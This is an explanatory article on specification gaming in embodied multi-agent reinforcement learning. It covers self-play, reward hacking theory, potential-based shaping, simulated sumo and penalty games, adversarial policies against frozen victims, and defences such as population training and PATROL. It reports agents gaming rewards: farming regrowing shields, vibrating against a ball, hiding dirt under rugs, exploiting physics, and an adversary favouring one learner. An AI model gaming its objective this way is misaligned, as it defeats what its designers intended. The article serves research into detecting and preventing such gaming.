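# Specification gaming and emergent tactics in embodied multi-agent reinforcement learning

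## How competing agents are trained and what counts as gaming the specification

Reinforcement learning produces behaviour by trial and error. A program, the agent, acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, at every step. A training procedure adjusts the agent to increase its total reward over the long run. In embodied multi-agent reinforcement learning, two or more agents control simulated or real bodies in the same space, so each agent's reward depends on what the others do. Researchers have trained simulated wrestlers, boxers and footballers this way, as well as racing drones. The agents often arrive at tactics that nobody programmed. They also exploit flaws in the physics, the rules or the reward to score in unwanted ways, which researchers call specification gaming or reward hacking.

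In one example, two simulated humanoids play on a small pitch with one ball. Many times a second, each agent receives an observation of the angles and speeds of its own joints and the positions of the ball and the other body. A learned rule, the policy, turns the observation into an action, which here is a command to every joint motor. The simulator then computes how the resulting forces affect both bodies and the ball. When the ball crosses a goal line, one agent receives a reward of +1 and the other −1. Both receive 0 at all other steps. Agents get no reward for walking, kicking or getting up after a fall, so if they learn to do these things, it is because doing so raises the odds of the +1. An emergent tactic is a behaviour like these, which agents learn because it helps them win and not because a reward term specifies it.

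### The Markov game

The standard model of such a contest is the Markov game, which Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, brought from game theory into machine learning. The prompt was a video game: Littman, in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, recalls wanting to apply reinforcement learning to one called "sumo" that a mentor had designed. A Markov game consists of:

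- a set of states S, where a state is everything the simulator needs to compute the next instant (here the positions and velocities of both bodies and the ball);
- a set of actions for each agent, A₁ and A₂;
- a transition rule T, which gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and both agents' actions;
- a reward function for each agent, R₁ and R₂;
- a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, by which a reward shrinks for every step the agent has to wait for it.

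Each agent is trained to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a goal ten steps away is worth about 0.35 of a goal now, so the discount favours winning early. The game is zero-sum if R₁ = −R₂ in every situation, as in the contest for the ball. Small additions to the reward can make it general-sum. For example, if the designer also penalises each agent for the energy its motors use, both can gain at once by moving less.

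Littman's test case was a contest for a ball on a four-by-five grid. Each player moves in one of four directions or stands still, and a player who tries to enter the other's square loses the ball to the other player. Littman observes that a good defensive move is therefore to stand where the other player wants to go. Only goals earn a reward, so the value of blocking comes from the transition rule. Most of the tactics that embodied agents learn also follow from the transition rules of their environments.

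### One round of self-play

If the opponent never changed, the transition rule could simply absorb it, and the game would shrink to a problem for one agent, which theorists call a Markov decision process. In self-play the opponent does change, because it is a current or past copy of the learner. For the two footballers one round runs like this:

1. The program loads the current policy into both bodies. Many projects sometimes give the opponent an older policy instead, which they draw from a league, a stored set of past or varied policies.
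2. The two bodies play a large number of short matches in simulation, and the program records every observation, action and reward.
3. For each recorded action, the program compares the discounted reward that followed with what the policy usually earns from a similar position.
4. It shifts the policy slightly (in practice, the weights of a neural network) so that actions with better results than usual become more likely and the others less so.
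5. It saves the new policy, and the next round starts with that policy on both sides.

In the early rounds both agents fall over almost at once, so a policy that stays upright and stumbles into the ball will win. Soon the opponent, a copy of the same policy, stays upright too, and an agent has to reach the ball first to win. When both are quick, the advantage goes to an agent that can shield the ball or block a shot. Each improvement stops being an advantage once the opponent shares it, and winning then takes a harder skill. Researchers call this sequence of tasks, which competing agents create for one another by improving, an autocurriculum. The designer does not specify any of the stages, and the difficulty stays roughly matched to the learner because the opponent is always about as good.

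*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of accounts of surprising behaviour in AI systems, quotes David Silver of the AlphaGo team on one of the best-known examples of such a sequence, from the Go program AlphaGo Zero. Over 40 days of self-play, the program arrived at the corner openings that human players had refined over many centuries, then replaced some of them with its own. Such progress is common but not guaranteed. Littman had already warned that two learners training each other can "lock up", settling into a pair of policies from which neither improves.

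### Why reward cannot show progress

In zero-sum self-play, researchers can't use rising reward as a sign of learning, as they can when one agent trains alone. The two rewards sum to zero and the players are copies of each other, so each player's average reward is zero both early in training, when they fall over, and at the end, when they play well. Most researchers instead measure progress with Elo ratings, which come from chess.

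An Elo rating measures an agent's strength from its wins and losses against a given set of opponents. If A has rating R_A and B has rating R_B, A's expected share of the points between them is 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)). A lead of 100 points corresponds to an expected score of 64 per cent. After each match, both ratings change in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected results, so they change a lot after an upset and very little after an expected win. Researchers can use the ratings to compare policies that never played each other, and so plot a whole training run on one scale.

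But the formula assumes that strength is a single number. This assumption fails for rock, paper, scissors and any other intransitive set of policies, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Suppose training drifts round such a cycle, and each new policy scores 64 per cent against the one before. If the ratings come only from matches between neighbours, they rise by 100 points with each new policy. After three changes, the agent is back at its original style of play and has not improved, but its rating is 300 points higher. The formula therefore predicts that it will score 85 per cent against its former self, when the true figure is 50 per cent.

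A varied set of opponents reduces this error without removing it, as Littman's grid football shows. One policy learned by ordinary Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, in matches against another learner of the same design. It won 99.5 per cent of its games against an opponent that moved at random and 76.3 per cent against a competent hand-written one. Littman then froze the policy and trained a challenger specifically to beat it, and the frozen policy won none of its games against that challenger. A policy from a more cautious algorithm, which plans for the worst case, won only 53.7 per cent against the hand-written opponent but still won 37.5 per cent against its own challenger. The first policy therefore did much better against the hand-written opponent but worse against a challenger, which is the more relevant test for an agent that will meet adaptive opponents.

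### Where gaming enters

Specification gaming means scoring well on the objective as written in a way its designer did not intend. Dharna and colleagues distinguish a flawed reward from an environment that does not enforce something the designer took for granted. They concede that the boundary is fuzzy, because reward and environment together define the task. When several agents learn together, each agent's environment includes the others, and gaming the objective through them differs enough to need separate treatment.

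Agents can game a reward formula without exploiting a bug. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of battles built on the computer game StarCraft II, the designers rewarded a team of agents for damaging enemy units' health or shields. One enemy race has shields that regenerate. Dharna and colleagues report that the agents learned to leave these units alive, let their shields recover and shoot them down again. The agents' shots were legal and the points were awarded correctly, but the formula gave more reward for prolonging a battle than for winning it.

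A physics exploit games the specification by relying on simulated physics that a real body would not meet. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, mention a simulated runner, the Half-Cheetah, whose training produced a cartwheel so much faster than earlier gaits that it broke the simulator. Agents that ride on top of boxes in a game of hide-and-seek are also using a physics exploit.

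Agents can game a specification by colluding. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment with PAIRED, a training method with three learners. A protagonist and an antagonist each tried to control a simulated body, while an adversary varied the resistance of a joint. The adversary and the antagonist were both rewarded with the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's, which the designers expected to produce tasks that were hard but feasible. Instead, the adversary appeared to tell the two apart, and it made the task much harder for the protagonist while making it easy for the antagonist. The researchers never fully established how it recognised them. Two players in a zero-sum contest cannot both benefit from collusion, since whatever one gains the other loses, but an agent can still score through a quirk of its training partner. Littman found that a self-trained Q-learning policy had, by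 luck, learned a defence that was perfect against a hand-written opponent but might have done badly against a slightly different one.

### Exploit or tactic?

A surprising behaviour can be either a tactic or an exploit. AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol broke the conventions of Go, and some players assumed that the operator had made a mistake. But the move was legal and helped to win the game, and professionals have since adopted the idea. For agents with bodies, a workable test is to ask whether the designer, on seeing the behaviour, would agree that it is a way of doing the task, whether it would work on a real body under real physics, and whether a referee would allow it. The behaviour is a tactic if the answer is yes to every question that applies, and an exploit if any answer is clearly no.

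By this test, standing in the attacker's path in grid football is a tactic. Farming the regrowing shields in StarCraft is an exploit because the designers wanted the agents to win the battle, even though the game's rules allow it.

Each of the test's three questions can be hard to answer. Designers usually judge a behaviour only after seeing it, so their verdict can depend on how much they like the result. The question about physics has no answer for a game that exists only in simulation. In other cases the answer is often a matter of degree, because nearly every simulated gait depends a little on friction that a real floor does not quite supply. Invented games have no referee or rule book apart from their own code, so whatever the code permits is in a sense within the rules. In such cases two competent people can disagree about the same behaviour, and it is useful to say which of the three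 questions they answer differently.

### Can a designer write a safe reward?

Skalse and colleagues turned the designer's question into mathematics. Call the reward as written the proxy, and suppose there is also a true reward that measures what the designer is after. Write J(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

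The proxy and true rewards are hackable if some change in behaviour raises the proxy score but lowers the true score. If no such change exists, the rewards are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that should clean three rooms, each worth 1. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks the attic alone (true value 1) above the bedroom and kitchen together (true value 2). Leaving part of the task out of the proxy is therefore sometimes harmless, but it is not obvious in advance when.

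The main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains, around at least one policy, all the slight random variations on it. On such a set, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same score, so no useful simplification of the true reward is fully safe. The theorem holds because a policy's expected total reward is a sum, over all situations and actions, of the reward there times how often the policy goes there (with later visits discounted), which makes it a linear function of those visit counts. Slight variations on a policy can shift the counts in any feasible direction. If the totals for two non-constant rewards don't increase in exactly the same direction, some of these shifts raise one total and lower the other, and each such shift is a way to hack. Restricting attention to policies that already score well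 on the proxy does not help, since that set contains its own slight variations.

The result reverses when the set of candidate policies is finite, and there is always some unhackable proxy that is not identical to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this slightly by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line.

The theorem concerns one agent and finitely many states, so it applies to a two-player contest only while the opponent's policy is fixed, and to humanoids with continuous movement only by analogy. A neural network with far fewer weights than the game has situations also cannot vary its behavior in each situation independently. For restricted infinite sets of policies, Skalse and colleagues give one example that admits a safe proxy and one that does not. They also stress that a hackable reward may not be hacked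 in practice, because training may never come near the bad pair of policies. The theorem is best read as showing that even a very careful designer cannot write a simple reward and know from its form alone that it is safe.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the definition to simulated physics. A simulator is exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in simulation but lower in the real world. This is again essentially unavoidable for large sets of policies, and here even restricting the set to a finite number of policies does not rule it out in general. The paper does give a weaker guarantee, that any such reversal stays small within a limited planning horizon.

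### The footballer that would not stop touching the ball

Agents that begin with random motor commands rarely score, so a reward for goals alone provides almost no training signal. Designers therefore add a shaping reward for intermediate steps. In the lecture slides *Shaping*, Parr (2024) describes a robot footballer that is rewarded both for scoring and for getting the ball. Repeated touches can earn more than a goal, so the robot "vibrates" against the ball without ever trying to score. A learner on a simulated bicycle failed in the same way in 1998. The experimenters, quoted in Klassen's (2016) slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, rewarded it for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

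A bonus for touching the ball can make repeated touches more rewarding than scoring. Suppose a footballer is one step from the ball, a goal is worth 1 and ends the match, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and each touch earns a bonus of 0.5. Touching the ball and then scoring gives a return of 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.40. Touching it, stepping back and touching it again indefinitely gives 0.5 × (1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …) = 0.5 / 0.19 = 2.63. With the other values unchanged, repeated touching gives the higher return for any bonus above about 0.21.

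Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found the form of shaping reward that avoids this. Start from the requirement that a round trip must earn nothing. Without discounting, a reward meets it if it behaves like altitude: give every state s a height Φ(s), the potential, and pay the agent Φ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to s′. A walker who comes back to the starting point has climbed exactly as much as it has descended. With discounting, the agent pays for its descent one step after the reward for its climb, so the payment counts for only γ times as much. To balance the books, the climb has to shrink by the same factor:

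F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The discounted shaping rewards along any path s₀, s₁, …, s_T sum to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), because the +γΦ(s₁) from the first step cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and so on. If Φ is zero wherever a match ends, the total is −Φ(s₀). In a match that never ends, the γᵀΦ(s_T) term goes to zero as T grows, leaving the same total. Every policy that starts in the same state therefore collects the same extra amount, so shaping cannot change the ranking of policies. The condition on final states matters because a nonzero potential there would reward the agent for ending the match in one state rather than another.

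For the footballer, let Φ be 0.5 at the ball and 0 elsewhere. Reaching the ball gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Stepping away gives −0.5, which is discounted to −0.45 because it comes one step later, so the round trip totals zero. Touching the ball and then scoring gives 0.45 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.90, the same as without shaping.

| Behaviour | Goals only | Plain touch bonus | Potential-based bonus |
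|---|---|---|---|
| Touch, then score | 0.90 | 1.40 | 0.90 |
| Touch and step back for ever | 0 | 2.63 | 0 |

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any shaping reward without this form, apart from a rescaling of the original reward, changes the best policy in some environments.

Competition needs a further result because the best policy depends on the opponent. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) shows that potential-based shaping preserves a game's Nash equilibria, the sets of policies from which no player gains by deviating alone. No other form of shaping is guaranteed to do this in general. Where a game has several equilibria, shaping may still affect which one the agents reach. A plain touch bonus does more harm in a contest than in solo training. If both footballers receive 0.5 per touch, both gain by letting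 each other have the ball in turn, so the game is no longer zero-sum and the players benefit from colluding.

The guarantee covers what the best policy is, but not how fast training reaches it. Ng, Harada and Russell reported large savings in learning time, and the experiments from their paper that Klassen presents were in small grid worlds. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based terms sped up training only marginally on a humanoid robot, although they tolerated rescaling much better than ordinary reward terms. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, trace part of the variation to the agent's initial value estimates and the size of the external rewards.

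Potential-based shaping also cannot repair a bad objective, since it preserves the underlying reward's ranking of policies. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained a cleaning agent on a sensor that counted cells without visible dirt, using potential-based shaping to speed up learning. The agent covered dirt with rugs or picked it up without delivering it to the bin. It scored 23 out of a possible 24 on the sensor, but its true score, the number of deliveries, was zero. After Osei added a penalty for both behaviours and some demonstrations of correct cleaning, the agent delivered two of the four pieces of dirt and covered none. The penalty targeted two exploits that Osei had already identified, and the experiment used a single fixed floor plan.

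## Simulated sumo and penalty kicks

The first contests between simulated bodies used evolution instead of reinforcement learning. In 1994 Karl Sims bred virtual creatures made of jointed blocks to compete for a cube. His page *Evolved Virtual Creatures* shows the results. Two creatures started on opposite sides of the cube. After eight simulated seconds, the program measured their distances from it, d₁ and d₂, and gave the first creature a score of 1 + (d₂ − d₁)/(d₁ + d₂). A creature could raise its score by getting close to the cube or by keeping its rival away. The best fifth of the population survived and reproduced, with random changes to their offspring's bodies and control systems. Some creatures evolved to shove their opponents aside, and others covered the cube with their bodies. The overall winner batted the cube sideways with one arm and caught it with the other.

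Sims tried to prevent gaming from the start. A tall creature could reach the cube by falling on it, so he placed the creatures behind slanting planes that forced tall bodies to start further back. He also expected evolution to find any bug in the simulated physics that leaked energy, and his page mentions outtakes with "unexpected methods of cheating".

### Four games and their rewards

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, kept the body designs fixed and used reinforcement learning to train the policies that control them. They built four two-player games in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with two kinds of body: a four-legged "ant" with 8 motorised joints and a humanoid with 17. Each agent observes its own joints, the contact forces on its body, and its opponent's position and joint angles.

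| Game | Task | Reward at the end of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Run to goal | Reach the opposite side first | +1000 for the winner, −1000 for the loser; −1000 each if neither arrives |
| You shall not pass | A runner tries to reach a line and a blocker tries to stop it | Runner: +1000 or −1000. Blocker: −1000 if the runner gets through, +1000 if it stops the runner and is standing at the end, 0 if it stops the runner but has fallen |
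| Sumo | Knock the opponent down or push it out of the ring | +1000 for the winner, −1000 for the loser; −1000 each for a draw |
| Kick and defend | A kicker takes a penalty against a goalkeeper | +1000 or −1000, with two bonuses of +500 for a successful goalkeeper: one for touching the ball and one for still standing |

These games are close to zero-sum, but Bansal and colleagues departed from zero-sum rewards where they cared how an agent won. In sumo, a draw carries the same penalty for each wrestler as a defeat, so two wrestlers that avoid each other both do badly. The blocker earns its full reward only if it is standing. The researchers added the goalkeeper's bonuses because these made its defending look more realistic, and they ended the match with a penalty of −1000 if the goalkeeper strayed too far from its goal.

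### Fading out the exploration reward

Bansal and colleagues began training with a shaping reward at every step, which they call the exploration reward, because an untrained humanoid almost never wins by accident. In sumo, a humanoid received 5 points for each step its body was above a set height and lost 5 for each step it was below. It also lost points for its distance from the centre of the ring, for motor effort and for hard impacts. In penalty kicks, the kicker gained points for forward speed and lost them for its distance from the ball and the ball's distance from the goal.

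The exploration reward then faded out. If s_t is the exploration reward at step t, R the result of the match and T its last step, the agent receives

r_t = α_t s_t + (1 − α_t) · 1[t = T] · R,

where 1[t = T] equals 1 on the last step and 0 on all others. The weight α_t falls linearly to zero over the first 500 rounds of training, or the first 1,000 in kick and defend. This typically takes up 10 to 15 per cent of a run. For the remainder, only the result of the match counts.

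To measure the effect, Bansal and colleagues trained other agents with the exploration reward permanently added to the match result. The wrestlers learned to do little more than stand up and move to the centre of the ring. The goalkeeper stayed upright without defending. The kicker carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it, and a properly trained goalkeeper stopped it easily. In both games, agents whose exploration reward had faded beat them by a clear margin.

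The published settings help explain why the wrestlers were passive. The discount factor was 0.995, so earning 5 points a step for standing forever is worth 5 / (1 − 0.995) = 1000, the same as the reward for a win. A wrestler that stands for n steps and then wins collects 1000 × (1 − 0.995ⁿ) for standing and 1000 × 0.995ⁿ for winning, again a total of 1000. This calculation ignores the smaller penalties and the time limit, after which a draw brings a penalty, but it shows that a wrestler could gain very little by attacking and risked losing the match if it tried.

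Unlike potential-based shaping, the exploration reward changes the ranking of policies until it fades out. Later training is then needed to undo any bad behavior the agents learned early on, but it is not guaranteed to do so.

### Choosing opponents from the past

Bansal and colleagues first trained each agent against the latest version of its opponent. In run to goal, one ant pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. Training against randomly chosen older versions was more stable, so they tested how far back to sample. They drew opponents uniformly at random from the versions between δv and v, where v is the number of the latest version. A δ of 1 means only the latest opponent is used, and a δ of 0 means the whole history is.

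They trained sumo agents with four values of δ and matched them against one another at the same stage of training, with 800 matches per comparison. The table gives each agent's average win rate against the other three. Draws count as neither wins nor losses.

| Opponents drawn from | Humanoid | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only (δ = 1) | 25% | 34% |
| Most recent fifth (δ = 0.8) | 40% | 36% |
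| Most recent half (δ = 0.5) | 63% | 36% |
| Whole history (δ = 0) | 35% | 50% |

Training against only the latest opponent gave the worst result for both the ant and the humanoid, but the best alternative differed between them. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an ant from early in training, which moves almost at random, is still a useful opponent in a small ring, whereas an early humanoid falls over within a few steps and offers no practice. The comparison appears to use one agent per setting, and they report that different random seeds often produced different behaviour, so the exact ranking is less certain than the large number of matches suggests. Researchers are still studying how to choose training opponents, and *AgilePE* (2026) compares three schemes for drones that chase and evade each other.

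Even with past opponents in the training, agents trained for a very long time became specialised against their own opponents and did worse against agents from other runs. Bansal and colleagues responded by training three policies together, each against current and past versions of all three. In humanoid sumo, the best policy from this group clearly beat the best of three policies trained separately. For ants it made little difference, perhaps because separate runs produced similar ants. The kickers also became specialised, to a fixed ball position. They did not learn to kick at all with full randomisation from the start, so the designers increased it gradually.

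### What the agents learned

The blocker in You Shall Not Pass learned to raise an arm, and the runner eventually learned to duck under it. Humanoid wrestlers adopted a stable stance and knocked opponents over with their heads. In one run, a wrestler learned to charge and its opponent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring. Kickers moved quickly left and right near the ball to mislead the goalkeeper, which used its arms and legs to block. The reward formula has no term for any of these movements, so they are emergent tactics. However, the evidence is mostly selected video, and Bansal and colleagues do not say how often each tactic occurred.

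"Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition" also tested whether the wrestlers' balance was useful outside a match. With no opponent present, the researchers pushed a humanoid sumo agent with bursts of simulated wind and counted the steps before it fell or left the ring, up to a maximum of 500. It lasted 372 steps on average at the weakest force and 123 at the strongest, while a humanoid trained alone to walk lasted 179 and 95. The result shows that the skill transfers, but because only the wrestler had practised resisting shoves, it does not show that competition is the best way to teach balance.

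### An opponent trained against a frozen agent

An agent that beats past versions of itself and agents from other runs can still lose to an opponent trained specifically to beat it, as Littman's grid football had already shown. Bansal and colleagues did not test their agents against such opponents, as *DiffFP* (2025) points out. But they published the agents, and Gleave, Dennis and colleagues ran this test on them in *Adversarial Policies* (2019).

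They call the published agent the victim and the new opponent the adversary. They first froze the victim's policy, so that it became part of the adversary's environment. If T is the game's transition rule, the adversary faces the rule

T_α(s, a_α) = T(s, a_α, a_v),

where a_α is the adversary's action and a_v is an action drawn from the victim's fixed policy. The adversary cannot inspect the victim's network or tamper with its inputs, so it can influence the victim only by moving its own body. It received a positive reward at the end of a match for a win and a negative one for a loss or a tie, with no exploration reward.

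Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary for 20 million steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. The victims had trained for between 680 million and 1.36 billion steps. Gleave and colleagues' slides on *Adversarial Policies* give these win rates against the median victim in each game:

| Game | Ordinary opponent | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| You shall not pass (as blocker) | 47% | 86% |
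| Kick and defend (as goalkeeper) | 80% | 93% |
| Sumo, humanoids | 71% | 63% |

According to AIhub's *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (2020), the adversaries that won as blockers and goalkeepers never stood up or touched the victim. They lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over or the kicker failed to score. In sumo, an adversary that falls loses immediately, so it learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell in 88 per cent of its matches while trying to tackle the kneeling adversary, but the adversary won only 45 per cent against the most resistant of the three victims.

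A replication, *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, found a similar pattern. Its goalkeeper won 81 per cent of matches, often because time ran out before the kicker kicked the ball. Its three sumo adversaries won 70, 12 and 36 per cent, so the attack's success in sumo depends heavily on the victim.

To test whether any unfamiliar opponent would beat the victims, Gleave and colleagues also matched them against an opponent that moved at random and one that lay limp. These opponents won less than 1 per cent of the time in sumo and you shall not pass. They won between 30 and 50 per cent of the time in kick and defend, so some of the adversary's success there may reflect kickers that would have missed anyway. The adversary pushed the victims' internal network activity further from normal than any other opponent did, though only slightly further than the random one. Since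 the random opponent rarely won in the first two games, unfamiliarity alone cannot explain the defeats. The adversary had found particular positions that led the victim to make mistakes.

### A victim that cannot see its opponent

Gleave and colleagues confirmed that the adversary was winning through what the runner observed, not by getting in its way. They blinded the runner by replacing its observation of the adversary's position with a fixed value typical of the start of a match, and left everything else unchanged. The blinded runner won 99 per cent of its matches against the same adversary that had beaten the sighted runner 86 per cent of the time.

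Blinding the runner made it weaker against an ordinary blocker, whose win rate rose from 47 to 78 per cent. The four policies therefore form an intransitive cycle: the adversary beats the sighted runner, which narrowly beats the ordinary blocker, which beats the blinded runner, which beats the adversary. This is surprising because wrestling and football seem like games in which better players reliably beat worse ones.

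More information would never hurt an ideal reasoner on average, because it could ignore whatever was irrelevant. The trained victims did not do this, so Gleave and colleagues suspected that they would be easier to attack when they observed more numbers under the adversary's control. They compared sumo between humanoids, where the victim observes 24 numbers for the adversary's joint positions, with sumo between ants, where it observes 15. The adversary did much worse against ants. This fits the hypothesis, but a four-legged body is also harder to topple, and a comparison of only two kinds of body cannot separate the two explanations.

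Czempin and Gleave (2022) provide a cleaner test in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*. In Simple Push, a two-dimensional game, a defender knows which of two landmarks is the real target and an aggressor does not. They found no successful adversary in the original game. They then added a channel that let each player send its opponent one of 50 meaningless symbols at each step. A good player should ignore the symbols, but adversaries now succeeded. The channel did not change the physics, the rewards or the movements available to either player, so stability cannot explain this result.

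### Winning without playing the game

The adversary's victories were legitimate under the rules that Gleave and colleagues used. The blocker wins if the runner does not reach the line, and is rewarded regardless of the reason. But a designer who wanted a blocker would not accept a policy that lies on the floor and works only because one particular runner reacts badly to seeing it. The policy is therefore an exploit by the first of the three questions for telling a tactic from an exploit, which is whether the designer would recognise the behaviour as a way of doing the task. Whether a referee would allow it depends on the game. A goalkeeper may lie down, but a real sumo wrestler who touches the ground with a knee loses.

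Gleave and colleagues also loosened the original rules. Bansal and colleagues gave a blocker 0 if it stopped the runner but had fallen, while Gleave and colleagues counted this as a full win. In sumo, Bansal and colleagues declared a tie if a wrestler fell before its opponent touched it. Gleave and colleagues gave the win to the wrestler left standing, so that an adversary could win without contact.

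The difference affects which strategy earns the blocker more. Under the original reward, a blocker that always lies down and stops the runner 86 per cent of the time would average 0.86 × 0 − 0.14 × 1000 = −140. An ordinary blocker that stops the runner 47 per cent of the time, and is always standing afterwards, would average 0.47 × 1000 − 0.53 × 1000 = −60. Ordinary blocking would therefore have scored slightly better, provided the blocker was still standing after more than about 83 per cent of its successes. But a standing requirement rules out only one form of the exploit. In sumo, where falling already meant defeat, the adversary found a kneeling position that still beat some victims.

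An exploit also does not have to look strange. In *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) trained sumo adversaries that controlled their body on only a fraction of the steps, while an ordinary policy controlled it on the rest. At equal win rates, the victim's observations were much closer to those of a normal match than when the adversary controlled every step. A designer who looks for contorted bodies could therefore miss such an attack.

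The adversary's behaviour is arguably a tactic, since the kicker's feints also work by changing what the goalkeeper sees, and Bansal and colleagues count those as skill. The difference is partly one of degree, because a feint is a small addition to a policy that can already kick, whereas the adversary had no other way to win and lost almost every match once the victim could not see it. The label matters less to the victim's designer, because either way the victim has a serious weakness that self-play did not reveal.

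### Retraining the victim

The obvious fix is to train the victim against the adversary. Gleave and colleagues did this in the game You Shall Not Pass, and the adversary's win rate fell from 87 to about 10 per cent. However, the retrained runner forgot how to deal with an ordinary blocker. Training against both kinds of opponent helped, though the ordinary blocker still won 57 per cent of the time, up from 48 per cent before any retraining. They then froze the retrained victims and trained new adversaries against them. These won at least as often as the first adversary had, and 88 per cent of the time in the match shown in their slides.

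Retraining the victim did change how the adversary won. The new adversary lay on the ground and physically tripped the runner. Gleave and colleagues took this as a sign that repeated retraining might eventually remove the weaknesses that depend on confusing the victim. In Go, which involves no physical bodies, *Iterated adversarial training* describes a victim that was still beatable after nine rounds of retraining.

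*Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that retraining agents against stronger adversaries makes them more resistant. Czempin and Gleave object that the study did not train a new adversary against the retrained victim. That test matters most, since retraining should make an agent resistant to the adversaries it trained against.

### Training against a population

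Czempin and Gleave tried to prevent the weakness by training one agent against many separately initialised opponents. They then attacked that agent with a new adversary. In Laser Tag, a grid game in which players score by hitting each other with a beam, an adversary needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to outperform an agent from ordinary self-play. Against an agent trained with 80 opponents, it needed almost twice as many. The defence took about 80 times the computing power, and adversaries that kept training still won eventually.

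In Simple Push, two opponents worked as well as sixteen. The agent did about as well against a new adversary as a self-play agent did against its usual partner. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents needed depends more on how many broad strategies a game allows than on how many variables describe its state. If so, training humanoids this way might take a manageable amount of computation, but Czempin and Gleave tested only these two simple games. Results from a more complex fighting video game are less encouraging. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained new opponents against agents in that game. Against an agent from a league, the new opponents won 94 per cent of the time on both sides of the screen, compared with 96 and 91 per cent against an agent trained without a league.

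### Searching for an equilibrium

A third approach changes the aim of training. In a zero-sum game, a policy that belongs to a Nash equilibrium has the best possible worst case. Write V(π, σ) for the first player's expected total reward when it uses policy π and its opponent uses σ. If π\* and σ\* form an equilibrium, then for every π and σ

V(π, σ\*) ≤ V(π\*, σ\*) ≤ V(π\*, σ).

The right-hand inequality means that no adversary σ can push the first player below its equilibrium score. In *PATROL*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023) designed a training method that uses several policies for each player to search for such a pair. They show that retraining victim and adversary in turn may never converge, even in simple games.

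They tested the method on all four games that Gleave and colleagues had used, and on simulated table tennis and StarCraft II. New adversaries won less often against PATROL's policies than against self-play policies, except in ant sumo, where there was little difference. The new adversaries also did no better on average against a PATROL policy than the opponent it had trained with, whereas against self-play policies they did better than the original opponent.

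Unlike retraining, PATROL did not weaken ordinary play. In one role of kick and defend, a published agent from Bansal and colleagues won 12 per cent of its matches against PATROL's policy and 52 per cent against a newly trained self-play policy. The proof behind PATROL is weaker support than these matches because it shows only that training approaches an equilibrium in the long run, under assumptions about how well a network can estimate the value of a position. It does not establish how vulnerable a humanoid is when training stops.

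Liu and colleagues pursued the same goal by making the adversary learn much faster than the victim. The adversary stays close to its best response as the victim changes, so the victim improves its worst case instead of adapting to one temporary opponent. They proved that this method converges for games with finitely many states and actions. The proof doesn't cover simulated sumo, which is continuous, so they tested the method there experimentally. Newly trained attackers won less often against victims trained this way than against victims trained through self-play or with both sides learning at the same speed.

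Both methods assume one opponent whose gain is the victim's loss. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that PATROL defends well in that case but not in settings with several parties, where simple retraining also does poorly. *Keep on Going* (2025), which trains humanoid movement skills against simulated attacks, argues that an attacker with a zero-sum reward may stop improving, which leaves the victim robust only to weak attacks. It proposes a separate reward for the attacker for making the robot fail in unsafe ways, which gives the designer a second objective to specify correctly.

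## Hide-and-seek with movable boxes and ramps

In the sumo and penalty games, agents had only their own bodies and, in one game, a ball. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) at the AI company OpenAI added loose boxes and ramps and trained two teams to play hide-and-seek. The agents received no reward for touching the objects, but they learned to build shelters and to break into them. After hundreds of millions of games, they also learned to ride boxes across the arena in a way that no real body could.

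### The arena

Each game runs in MuJoCo, the simulator that Bansal and colleagues used for sumo. A game has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes and two movable ramps. At least three of the boxes are elongated, which makes them useful as walls. The program also randomly generates fixed walls and rooms for each game.

The bodies are much simpler than humanoids. Each agent is a sphere, so it does not have to learn to walk or balance, and its policy makes three choices at every step:

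- how to move, by setting a force along two horizontal directions and a torque that turns the body;
- whether to grab, which binds the agent to the nearest object for as long as the action stays on;
- whether to lock, which fixes an object in place until a member of the same team unlocks it.

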